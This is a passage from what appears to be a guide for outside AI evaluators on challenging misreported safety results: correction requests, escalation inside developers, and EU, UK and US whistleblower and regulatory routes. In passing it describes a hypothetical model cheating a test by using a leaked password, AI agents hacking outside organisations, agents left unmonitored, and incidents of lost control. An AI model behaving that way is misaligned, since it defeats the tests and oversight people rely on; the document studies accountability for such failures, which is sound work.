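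*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but comparing public documents cannot show whether the companies' internal evidence contradicts them.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research is more useful, because METR saw non-public material and separated objections to the reasoning ("analytical rigor") from objections to how Anthropic had presented the evidence ("adequacy of information"). Misreporting would normally appear under the second heading.

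Anthropic's argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR objected to Anthropic's reasoning. It said the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an estimate of 45% would have counted as reassuring. It also said the survey's title and framing may have nudged people towards low answers.

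One of METR's objections was to Anthropic's statement that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Five of them had at first answered differently, as Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card, and the company had then followed up with each. Anthropic later told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR called the published sentence "not accurate" and suggested saying that one participant had not directly answered and the other fifteen had put the chance below 50%. It rated the issue "significant", the middle of its three grades, meaning the issue adds real uncertainty but does not overturn the report's main conclusion.

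This looks like an error because the wrong count covered one person in 16, Anthropic itself supplied the fact that exposed it, and METR expected the company to correct the sentence. METR agreed that the risk was very low, though it relied on other evidence. It published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed the corrections, so the original error stays on the record.

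METR's other reviews of Anthropic found less to correct. In its review of the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR judged the evidence "generally clearly represented" but called several supporting claims weak. METR (2025) found the evidence in an earlier sabotage report clear and the redactions accurately marked. In each of these reviews, Anthropic's reasoning was a bigger problem than its facts. But the reviews cover only one company, which volunteered for scrutiny, so they are weak evidence about other companies.

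### Disputes over the accuracy of a published account

The figures for GPT-6 Astra are a good test of what outsiders can establish alone. When OpenAI first published its launch post on 3 September 2026, it gave the model's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) as 4.2%. Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that the published rate had fallen to 2% by that evening and returned to 4.2% by the next day. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI replied that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the surrounding software and the run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate.

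OpenAI's reply is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate whether a change from 4.2% to 2% could be due to chance. Some of the other changes favoured Anthropic's models, which is weak evidence against deliberate manipulation. The archived copies prove that the figure changed but do not show why.

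In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework and that the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". A reader can't settle the dispute from the framework's text. The best evidence would be a document from before the release showing how OpenAI's staff understood the rule.

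Developers also correct themselves. The day after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it revised the card's account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside evaluator, to match the latest version of Eleos's report, and listed the change at the front of the document. A developer that wanted to misrepresent an evaluator would be unlikely to make and disclose such a correction.

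A larger correction followed in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's bioweapon filters had not run on some contractors' traffic for eleven months. Anthropic had rated the risk from its models as very low in February. It revised that rating to low, explaining that the February report had not considered the platforms these contractors used at all. If staff responsible for that report had known about the gap, the same facts would point to misreporting. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, but outsiders have only its word that those staff did not know.

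The August report also shows how disclosure affects whether a misleading passage counts as misreporting. Anthropic asked its own model Mythos 5 to compare a draft with internal records, and the model judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticism fair and left the section largely unchanged, but published the criticism with it. Had it withheld the criticism, it would have knowingly published an account that was too reassuring.

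### Query, correctable error or suspected misreporting

A finding is a **query** when at least one of the seven checks could still explain the discrepancy. To raise a query, the evaluator needs only the published sentence, its own record, and a list of the settings it could not confirm, and it should not offer a theory about the cause. The changes to Astra's hallucination rate are queries, and so is the hypothetical 30% until the evaluator learns about the 11 exclusions. Most discrepancies should start as queries because the developer usually has the missing detail.

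A **correctable error** is a statement that the evaluator can show to be wrong, with no sign that the developer knew. The evaluator needs a document that contradicts the statement, such as a run log or the evaluator's final report, and wording that would be accurate. METR's objection to the survey sentence included both. The evaluator should also say whether the correction changes the conclusion, since a missing bioweapons result is more urgent to correct than a mistyped decimal.

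For **suspected misreporting**, the evaluator needs evidence on three points. The statement must be false or misleading about something that would change a reader's view of the model's safety. The records must rule out innocent explanations, or the developer must have had a fair chance to explain and given an explanation that does not fit the facts. There must also be some sign that the developer knew the statement was false or misleading, or did not care whether it was. An outsider usually cannot prove intent, but dated records can come close, such as an email showing that the developer had the right figure before it published the wrong one, an exclusion rule written after the results came in, or the same false sentence in a second document after the evaluator had sent a correction. A refusal to answer is weaker evidence, because a developer may also stay silent on legal advice or to protect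 a trade secret.

In the hypothetical example, excluding 11 successes without disclosing it would meet the first requirement. This would also meet the other two if the evaluator could show that it reported 15 successes in writing, that it objected to the reclassification before release, and that the developer still wrote that external testing found a rate below 10%.

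## Asking the developer for a correction and escalating inside the company

Most disputes over a published safety result should start with a short letter to the developer. This is the obvious first step for a query or a correctable error, but an evaluator who suspects misreporting has more to consider before sending one.

### What to put in the request

A good correction request identifies the disputed sentence, the evidence against it, the correction sought, a deadline, and what the evaluator will do if nothing changes. In the earlier example of the simulated company network, the request might read:

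> Your system card of 3 March gives the success rate in external testing as "below 10%". Our final report, which we sent to your evaluations team on 20 February, records 15 successes in 50 runs, or 30%. We understand that your staff later reclassified 11 of the 15 as cheating. Please replace the sentence with: "The external evaluator recorded 15 successes in 50 runs. We reclassified 11 of them as cheating, because the model had found a password that the test's designers left in a file by mistake." Please make this change by 17 March or tell us what we have got wrong. If you do neither, we will take the matter to your head of safety and publish our own result, as our agreement allows.

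The letter requesting a correction quotes the disputed sentence and dates it because developers revise system cards, sometimes within hours. The evaluator should save a copy of the page before writing the letter. METR supplied replacement wording when it objected to Anthropic's sentence about its employee survey. Doing so makes it easy for the developer to agree and hard for it to respond with a vaguer sentence.

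The letter also does not accuse anyone of lying. The sentence needs correcting whatever the motive was. An accusation would probably send the letter straight to the company's lawyers and could expose the evaluator to a defamation claim.

Two weeks is a reasonable deadline for a change of wording. Anthropic took only a day to revise its account of Eleos AI Research's findings in the Claude Mythos Preview card. A shorter deadline makes sense if a customer or regulator is about to rely on the reported result.

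The evaluator should threaten only steps that its contract or the law allows and that it is willing to take. It should never offer silence in return for money or another contract, which could amount to extortion. It also shouldn't promise to keep the matter from the authorities, since it may need them later.

An evaluator that suspects misreporting may do better to ask how the developer arrived at "below 10%" before showing its own records. An honest team would probably mention the 11 exclusions immediately. If the team's explanation contradicts the run logs, the evaluator has learned something it might have missed by sending all its evidence in the first letter.

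### Whether to go to the developer first

The main argument for going to the developer first is speed. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found a bug that left some AI agents' activity unmonitored, and Charnock and colleagues report that the company fixed it in less than 24 hours. Corrections may come more slowly, because withdrawing a reassuring claim may embarrass the developer, whereas fixing a bug helps it. The developer may also hold the one document that explains the discrepancy. Even if it refuses to help, the evaluator can later show a regulator that the company had a fair chance to respond.

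The argument against asking for a correction is that the letter warns the developer. Staff could then prepare a story, cut off the evaluator's access or delete records. An evaluator that works only on company equipment might lose its own notes the same day. The developer can also delay by repeatedly asking for clarification while customers continue to rely on the false claim. If only one outside organisation ran the test, even an unsigned letter reveals who is complaining.

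Data from other industries offer evidence both for and against reporting internally first. AIWI, a group that campaigns for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites figures from the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The whistleblower had reported internally first in 75% of successful SEC whistleblower cases, but also in 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented.

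The two figures describe different groups of people. If they described the same group, retaliation would be about six times as common among those who reported internally first ((0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 6.3). Some difference would be expected anyway, because an employer can hardly retaliate against someone whose report it doesn't know about. Most of these people were presumably employees, whereas an evaluator is more likely to face a lawsuit or lose access.

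An evaluator with a query or a correctable error to report should almost always write to the developer first. For suspected misreporting, the order should depend on whether the evidence would still be available after the developer is warned. An evaluator who lawfully holds copies of the key records loses little by writing to the developer first. If the only proof is on the developer's servers, the evaluator should get legal advice and consider going to an authority before contacting the developer, because a warning cannot be taken back.

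### Three steps up

If the developer ignores or rejects the request, the evaluator can take it to someone more senior. Charnock and colleagues propose three steps for embedded assessments:

1. The evaluator shares all its findings with a designated senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. That person is formally accountable for the company's response.
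2. Serious or unresolved concerns go to an independent oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
3. If those bodies fail to deal with a particularly serious concern, such as a potential breach of the law or an imminent threat to safety, the evaluator sends a largely unredacted report to a government body.

The paper does not define "serious" or "unresolved". In a misreporting case, an evaluator could treat a request as unresolved if the deadline passes without a correction or an explanation that fits the records. The evaluator could treat the matter as serious if the true result might have changed the developer's decision to release the model.

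The senior employee at the first step may have reasons to play down a bad finding, and may even have approved the disputed document. In that case, it makes sense to go straight to the second step. Many developers also don't document such a role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers and found that only Anthropic's described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail. The median score on that point was 0%.

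The second step depends on the oversight body's independence and its power to make management act. OpenAI's committee is part of the company's own board. Anthropic's trust chose not to order an outside review of the August 2026 risk report, which raises some doubt about how it would handle an evaluator's complaint. Charnock and colleagues also note that once a visit ends, an evaluator may not learn whether the company acted until the next visit. This matters less for a false statement in a system card, since anyone can check whether the developer has changed it.

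The third step is hard to secure while assessments are voluntary. A developer that admits evaluators who may report it to the government takes on legal and reputational risks, which it can avoid by admitting no evaluators or choosing a less demanding one. The paper recommends starting with escalation only as far as the board or another oversight body, and lists escalation to government as a later extension.

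### What developers' reporting policies offer outsiders

Without agreed steps, an evaluator has to use the developer's existing channels, most of which are designed for staff. OpenAI (2026) revised its Raising Concerns Policy in January, and Meta (2026) reissued its Code of Conduct in February. Google DeepMind uses Google's Code of Conduct and the helpline of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Microsoft's *How to report a concern* directs people to a web portal, a phone line and a postal address.

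Anthropic's policy of December 2025 covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. xAI has published little, but it answered the survey in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). In the table, "none found" means no public commitment turned up, though the company may still have one.

| Developer | Policy and date | Contractors and outsiders | Anonymity | Promised reply | Route to the board |
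|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anyone providing services to OpenAI | Yes, and staff can reply through the system | For misconduct, a target of 2 business days to acknowledge and an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, notice when the review ends | Audit Committee or Safety and Security Committee, if staff refer the matter |
| Anthropic | Policy of December 2025, as described by AIWI | Apparently includes research partners and evaluation organisations | Yes | None found | None found. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the president if they concern that officer |
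| Google DeepMind | Google, January 2024, and the Alphabet helpline | Temps, vendors and contractors | Yes, but the reporter must check back for questions | None found | Audit Committee, by post, for complaints about the chief executive, the chief executive's direct reports or senior vice presidents |
| Meta | Meta, February 2026 | Contingent workers can use their own company's process | Yes, according to an older code from Meta | None found | None found |
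| Microsoft | Microsoft, copy of April 2026 | Apparently anyone | Yes, where national law permits | None found, but reporters can check the status online | None found |
| xAI | Future of Life Institute, November 2025 | No public policy found | No public policy found | None found | None found |

A contracted evaluator probably counts as "providing services to OpenAI", but a peer reviewer or an academic working alone does not. Microsoft's portal looks the most open to complete outsiders, since it gives employees a separate address for further guidance. Anthropic says in its *Voluntary Commitments* that members of the wider research community can report concerns informally, which gives academics a way to raise them. Meta's older code sent contingent workers to their company's contact person for Meta, while the current one mentions their own company's escalation process. An evaluator's employee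 who followed that advice might end up reporting the concern to their own manager.

OpenAI handles a complaint differently depending on how the evaluator labels it. The company investigates "misconduct", which includes breaches of the law and intentional violations of its own AI safety policies, and may notify the board's Audit Committee. It handles an "AI safety concern" through a review that it says is not a formal investigation, and staff decide whether to pass the concern to the Safety and Security Committee. A complaint that the safeguards are weaker than the system card claims could easily be handled as a safety concern. An evaluator with evidence of a knowingly false statement should call the complaint a misconduct report and name the law or policy that the statement violated.

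OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all told the Future of Life Institute that their policies protect people who report in good faith, even if they are not certain. However, AIWI warns that an internal policy creates no legally enforceable rights unless it says so explicitly. A clause in the evaluation contract gives an outsider stronger protection. Still, OpenAI's policy states that the people it covers may report to an outside authority without telling the company first, and an evaluator could cite this if OpenAI later objected.

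### How section 10A binds financial auditors

Financial auditors in the United States follow similar steps, but the law requires them to. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, applies when a public company's auditor comes across signs that the company may have broken the law. Suppose the auditor finds invoices for sales that never took place:

1. The auditor determines whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it affects the accounts. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, it informs management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the audit, knows too.
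2. The auditor must report directly to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and the auditor expects this failure to justify resigning or departing from its standard audit report.
3. The company has one business day after the board receives the report to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the auditor doesn't receive the copy in time, it has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It must do this even if it resigns.

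Only the last two steps have fixed deadlines, so a hesitant auditor could spend months on the first two. But once the auditor reports to the board, the SEC should hear about it within days, even if the company objects.

Several legal rules make the procedure binding. The auditor has a duty to report, and the SEC can fine it for wilfully failing to send the report. Private parties cannot sue the auditor over what it says in that report. The company also cannot do without auditors, because the law requires public companies to file audited accounts.

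AI evaluators mostly lack these supports. A developer that uses an evaluator voluntarily can end the arrangement after a dispute and still release its models. No general rule requires evaluators to report a false system card, names the authority that should receive the report or sets a deadline. Illinois' requirement for an annual outside audit provides one of the missing supports, because developers covered by it will need an auditor.

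A contract could copy some of section 10A. It could require the evaluator to report an uncorrected false statement directly to the board, give the board a few days to respond, and then let the evaluator report it to a named authority. The developer could promise not to sue over the report. But the contract could not stop anyone else from suing, such as an investor who lost money when the report came out, and it could not give a regulator the power to punish an evaluator for staying silent.

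The trigger would also need to be different, because Section 10A's trigger is a possible illegal act, and a misleading sentence in a system card may not break any law. A contract could use a broader trigger, such as any statement about the evaluator's work that the developer fails to correct by the agreed deadline.

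## Reporting to authorities in the European Union and the United Kingdom

If a developer won't correct a false statement, the evaluator can report it to a public authority. In the European Union the obvious one is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. These are models that can perform many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The United Kingdom has no equivalent regulator, and its whistleblowing law mainly protects people against their own employers.

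### How misreporting could break the AI Act

The AI Act does not expressly require system cards to be truthful, so a report to the AI Office should connect the misleading statement to a duty the Act does impose.

Under Article 53, developers must keep technical documentation on each model, including its test results, and give it to the AI Office on request. Article 55 adds duties for developers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, these developers must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

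In the earlier example, the developer reported 15 successful break-ins in 50 runs as a success rate "below 10%". If the developer's technical documentation gives the full count and explains why it reclassified 11 successes, the system card may mislead the public without breaching Article 53. If the documentation also gives the rate as "below 10%" and omits the reclassification, the case for a breach is much stronger. Article 55 is relevant if the developer relied on the lower figure to avoid assessing a risk or adding a safeguard.

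Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to send the AI Office a Model Report on each of their most advanced models, explaining why they consider the risk acceptable. They also agree to include any available reports from independent external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The AI Office might therefore already have the evaluator's 30% figure alongside the developer's "below 10%". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

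A signatory that breaks a promise in the voluntary Code does not automatically breach the Act. But the Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, so a report about a signatory should cite the relevant part of the Code as well as the article of the Act.

The clearest breach would be a false answer to the Commission. Article 91 forbids developers to give "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a Commission request, and doing so is a separate ground for a fine. An evaluator's report can therefore be useful even if the system card broke no rule, because it can lead the Commission to ask about the 50 runs. The developer then has to give the true count or risk a fine for repeating the misleading one.

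How far the Act applies to testing before release is unsettled. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the AI Office may have no power over a false statement about a model that the developer never placed on the EU market.

### What the Commission can do

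Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to comply or to withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a report about OpenAI's o3, for example, might not lead to action before then.

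The AI Office's power to evaluate models may matter most for suspected misreporting, because few outsiders can repeat a developer's tests. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office can use this power when the information a developer supplied is insufficient, or after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the same access that employees have, including source code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It can also make the developer turn off any logging that would reveal what the Commission's testers are doing.

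In the example, the Commission could demand the run logs and then appoint independent experts to repeat the test. It would probably not choose the original evaluator, because it must consider any contract an expert has had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. The Commission has five years from the misconduct to impose a fine, and each formal step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. An evaluator who discovers an old false statement may therefore still be able to report it in time for a fine.

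The AI Office began using its powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The requests covered independent external evaluation, among other topics. According to Constantin, Euronews reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations, and that it had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had asked both companies for more information by late November. The reported questions are about the incidents and the companies' safety practices, so they show little about how the Commission would handle an evaluator's allegation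 that a developer had misreported a test.

Staff numbers may limit what the AI Office can check. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety at 40. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. For now, an evaluator can help by sending a short comparison of the published sentence with the records, so that an official can see the discrepancy without reconstructing the test.

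### The AI Office's three channels

| Channel | Who may use it | What to submit | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a company that provides a general-purpose model, or an AI system that the AI Office supervises. They may stay anonymous. | A report in any official EU language, with supporting documents | The AI Office confirms receipt within 7 working days, says within 14 whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within 3 months, or 6 in exceptional cases. |
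| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation that gives a name and contact details | A web form with the country of the incident and a detailed description | The complainant gets a reference number. The AI Office says if the complaint is outside its remit and may, with consent, refer it to another authority. |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on another company's model and give their names | A signed form, sent by email, that explains why the company qualifies and gives reasons and evidence | The complainant gets a reference number and the Commission examines the complaint. If it opens formal proceedings, it must hear the complainant before closing them without a decision. |

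Most evaluators will need the whistleblower tool, but sources differ on who may use it. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's list, which includes current and former employees, "a self-employed collaborator", shareholders and members of the company's governing bodies. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), the source of the response times in the table, adds contractors. AIWI, in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), interprets the rule as covering anyone who learned the information in a professional context. AIWI advised the AI Office on the tool, so it probably knows what the drafters intended, but it also has a stake in the tool's success. Under all three descriptions, someone the developer hired to test a model can use the tool, but a peer reviewer may not qualify.

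According to AIWI, three staff members receive the reports and need the reporter's consent before they share identifying information.

The complaints tool is for complaints about AI systems, such as a chatbot that doesn't tell users they are talking to a machine. Peer reviewers and independent academics can use it because it requires no connection to the developer, but the European Commission excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties that a misleading safety report could breach.

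The Future of Life Institute suggests a possible way around this exclusion. Under Article 85, anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products comply with the Act. That authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model developer. The institute acknowledges that this reading is unconfirmed, and its analysis predates the July 2026 amendments.

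The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about Articles 53 to 55, but an evaluator that only tests models is not a downstream provider. A company that sells medical software built on a model the evaluator tested would be one, and it could cite the evaluator's published findings in a complaint. The company might hesitate to accuse its own supplier. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the accused company can access the file, which the Commission keeps for ten years after closing it.

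If the Commission moves towards a fine, the developer will probably see some of the documents a reporter has sent. Under the European Commission's procedural regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents agrees that the accused company may get access to them. The company receives the documents that the Commission relies on, with confidential information removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, though in exceptional cases the Commission may withhold a document if disclosure would do too much harm. It is unclear how this fits with the whistleblower tool's promise about consent. A cautious reporter would remove names and other identifying details from attachments before uploading them.

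The Commission's descriptions of the three channels give no figures for the reports received.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the panel must vote to issue it (at least 31 members when all seats are full). The AI Office can then ask for more information. Once the alert is complete, the office has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or take other measures.

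An alert must concern a model that poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. A false sentence in a system card is not enough by itself. In the example, the evaluator would need to persuade members that a model which breaks into a simulated company network in 30% of attempts endangers real companies in Europe.

Outsiders cannot issue an alert, but they can bring evidence to someone who can. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists the members, who include Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research. Three members can ask for a hearing with outside witnesses, although the Commission publishes who took part and what they concluded. It is doubtful whether a private message to one member counts as a report to an authority for whistleblower protection, so sending the report through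 the whistleblower tool first would be safer.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The Commission's account of the panel's work, last updated in early November, mentions no qualified alert.

### What the Whistleblower Directive protects

The Whistleblower Directive (Directive 2019/1937) requires EU member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Since 2 August 2026, these laws have included the AI Act. Anyone who used the AI Office's reporting tool in its first eight months, before this change, had to rely mainly on confidentiality for protection, unless the conduct they reported also breached a law the Directive already covered, such as a product safety rule.

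To be protected, a reporter must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true at the time of the report and that it concerns a breach within the Directive's scope. Reasonable suspicion is enough, so the evaluator doesn't have to prove that the developer intended to deceive anyone. In the example, the run logs and the evaluator's final report would probably satisfy the first condition. The second is less certain because it is unclear when a misleading system card breaches the AI Act. Naming the relevant article and explaining how the card may breach it would help show that the belief was reasonable, even if the AI Office later disagreed. People who knowingly report false information get no protection and may face penalties.

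The reporter can report to an authority without first telling the developer. The Directive treats a report to an EU body, such as the AI Office, the same way as a report to a national authority.

The Directive sets stricter conditions for public disclosure. It protects someone who goes public after reporting to an authority and seeing no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. It also protects someone who publishes immediately because they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that it would probably achieve nothing, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence. Three months is a long time in AI development, so an evaluator with a contractual right to publish is in a much better position than one relying on these protections.

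Article 21 overrides confidentiality agreements. A reporter who meets the conditions does not violate any restriction on disclosure if they reasonably believed they needed to disclose the information to reveal the breach. In the example, this protection would probably cover the run logs and the emails about the 11 exclusions, but not unrelated source code. The article also protects the reporter from liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself, such as hacking. National rules on classified information and legal privilege still apply.

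Article 24 prevents people from signing these rights away, whether through a confidentiality clause with no exception for authorities or a clause that sends disputes to private arbitration. The weak contract terms described earlier are therefore less dangerous in the EU, though an evaluator who doesn't know the law may still obey them.

The Directive also bans retaliation, including cancelling a services contract early and blacklisting someone across an industry. Once a reporter shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, whoever caused it has to prove that it was justified on other grounds. A refusal to offer another contract would be harder to challenge.

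All these rights depend on national law, because a directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve. An evaluator in Berlin relies on a German statute, and one in Dublin relies on an Irish one. Before reporting, they should check that the national statute reflects the Directive's extension to the AI Act.

### Which outsiders the Directive covers

The Directive covers people who learned of a breach in a "work-related context", meaning through work activities in which they could suffer retaliation for reporting it. This includes many evaluators, because the breach can be at another organisation they had contact with through their work.

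| Reporter | Likely position | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor | Protected. The Directive names self-employed people and those who work for contractors and suppliers. | Little, if the law of an EU country governs the contract |
| Unpaid evaluator | Probably protected when testing by arrangement with the developer, because the Directive names volunteers. | Whether testing a public model alone, as a hobby, counts as a work-related context |
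| Evaluator organisation | Protected from retaliation over a report by someone who works for it. | Whether it has any protection when it reports in its own name |
| Peer reviewer | Arguable. A university researcher is a worker and may review papers as part of the job. | Whether reviewing for a journal counts as contact with the developer through work |
| Evaluator based outside the EU | Can use the AI Office's tool, but usually without the Directive's protection. | Whether choosing an EU country's law in the contract is enough to gain protection |

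The Directive defines a reporting person as a human being, so an evaluation organisation may not be protected if it reports in its own name. If its board sends the AI Office a report on the organisation's letterhead and the developer then cancels the organisation's contract, the developer could argue that no protected person made a report. If the employee who ran the test reports instead, the Directive protects both the employee and the organisation they work for. It therefore makes sense for that employee to submit the report in their own name, even when the whole organisation supports it.

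Evaluators outside the EU have less protection. AIWI says that the protection against retaliation applies to people whose contracts fall under EU law. A Californian evaluator with a Californian contract can still use the AI Office's tool, but the Directive would not bind a California court if the developer sued for breach of confidence. Several leading evaluators and most of the largest developers are American, so this gap affects many of the people most likely to notice misreporting.

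### Whistleblowing law in the United Kingdom

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 is the UK's equivalent of the Whistleblower Directive, which does not apply there. The Act protects "workers" from dismissal or other harm by their employer for making a disclosure. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety.

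The UK has no law that requires honest system cards, but a UK worker could rely on a suspected breach of foreign law, such as the EU's AI Act. The worker might also be able to report a false claim about safeguards against biological weapons as a danger to health or safety.

It is harder to tell whether an outside evaluator is a worker. Employees are workers, and so are people who agree to do work personally for someone who is not their client or customer. A specialist who spends three months testing models in Google DeepMind's London office, under the company's direction, may be a worker. A consultant with several clients who invoices the company for a report probably isn't. Volunteers and peer reviewers usually fall outside the Act.

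An employee of an evaluation organisation is a worker of that organisation, not of the developer. The Act would protect them if their employer dismissed them for raising a concern, including one raised with the developer responsible. It would not normally help if the developer ended its contract with the organisation or sued.

Embedded evaluators may have a better argument. The Act extends to people supplied by one organisation to work for another, if either or both organisations largely set the terms of the work. In *Day v Health Education England* (2017), the Court of Appeal accepted that a junior doctor could have a claim against a training body as well as the hospital trust that employed him. An evaluator working at a developer's office under the developer's rules could make a similar argument, but its success would depend on who had set the terms in practice.

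UK law is also weaker on confidentiality agreements. The Act voids clauses that stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, but only in agreements between the worker and their employer, so it normally doesn't cover an agreement between an evaluation organisation and a developer. The evaluator might still argue in court that the public interest justified the disclosure. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), the Court of Appeal allowed a newspaper to publish leaked documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of a breath-testing device used by the police. The facts resemble a case of misreported safety tests, but relying on a judge to accept this argument would be a considerable risk for an evaluator.

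### Who can receive a report in the UK

In the UK, workers get protection most easily when they report to their employer, a lawyer or a "prescribed person". A prescribed person is a regulator or other body that the government has listed for particular subjects. The list has no general entry for AI safety. Ministers amend it often, so anyone planning to report should check the current version.

Some listed bodies could handle part of a complaint. The Information Commissioner's Office deals with misuse of personal data, for example, and Ofcom with online safety. The Competition and Markets Authority covers consumer protection and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. It would have to show that the false claim was likely to affect ordinary customers' decisions. That would be difficult if the claim appeared only deep in a system card, but easier if the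 developer repeated it in an advertisement.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more relevant expertise than any of these regulators. But it is part of a government department and has no regulatory powers, so it cannot order a developer to hand over run logs, correct a system card or pay a fine. If it already has access to the model, it could repeat the disputed test, ask the developer about the discrepancy, publish its own result or alert ministers. It might hesitate to publish, because it relies on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models and the developer could refuse it access to the next one.

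AISI is not a prescribed person, so a worker who reports to it must meet stricter conditions, similar to those for going to the press. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must show that the disclosure was reasonable in the circumstances. They must also have a recognised reason for going outside the usual channels, such as having already raised the matter with their employer. The same conditions would probably apply to a worker in the UK who used the EU AI Office's tool.

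Most prescribed persons must publish the number of whistleblowing disclosures they receive each year. AISI has no such duty, and disclosures about AI safety made to other bodies would be hard to pick out from those bodies' totals.

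## Reporting under California, New York and Illinois law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on how AI developers must manage and disclose the most serious risks. California's main law, SB 53, already bans some false statements about safety. Anyone can report a suspected breach to the state's attorney general, but the law protects only certain employees from retaliation.

### The false statements that SB 53 bans

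California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million, which it calls large frontier developers. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The law prohibits all developers it covers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such a statement about whether they are following their own safety frameworks.

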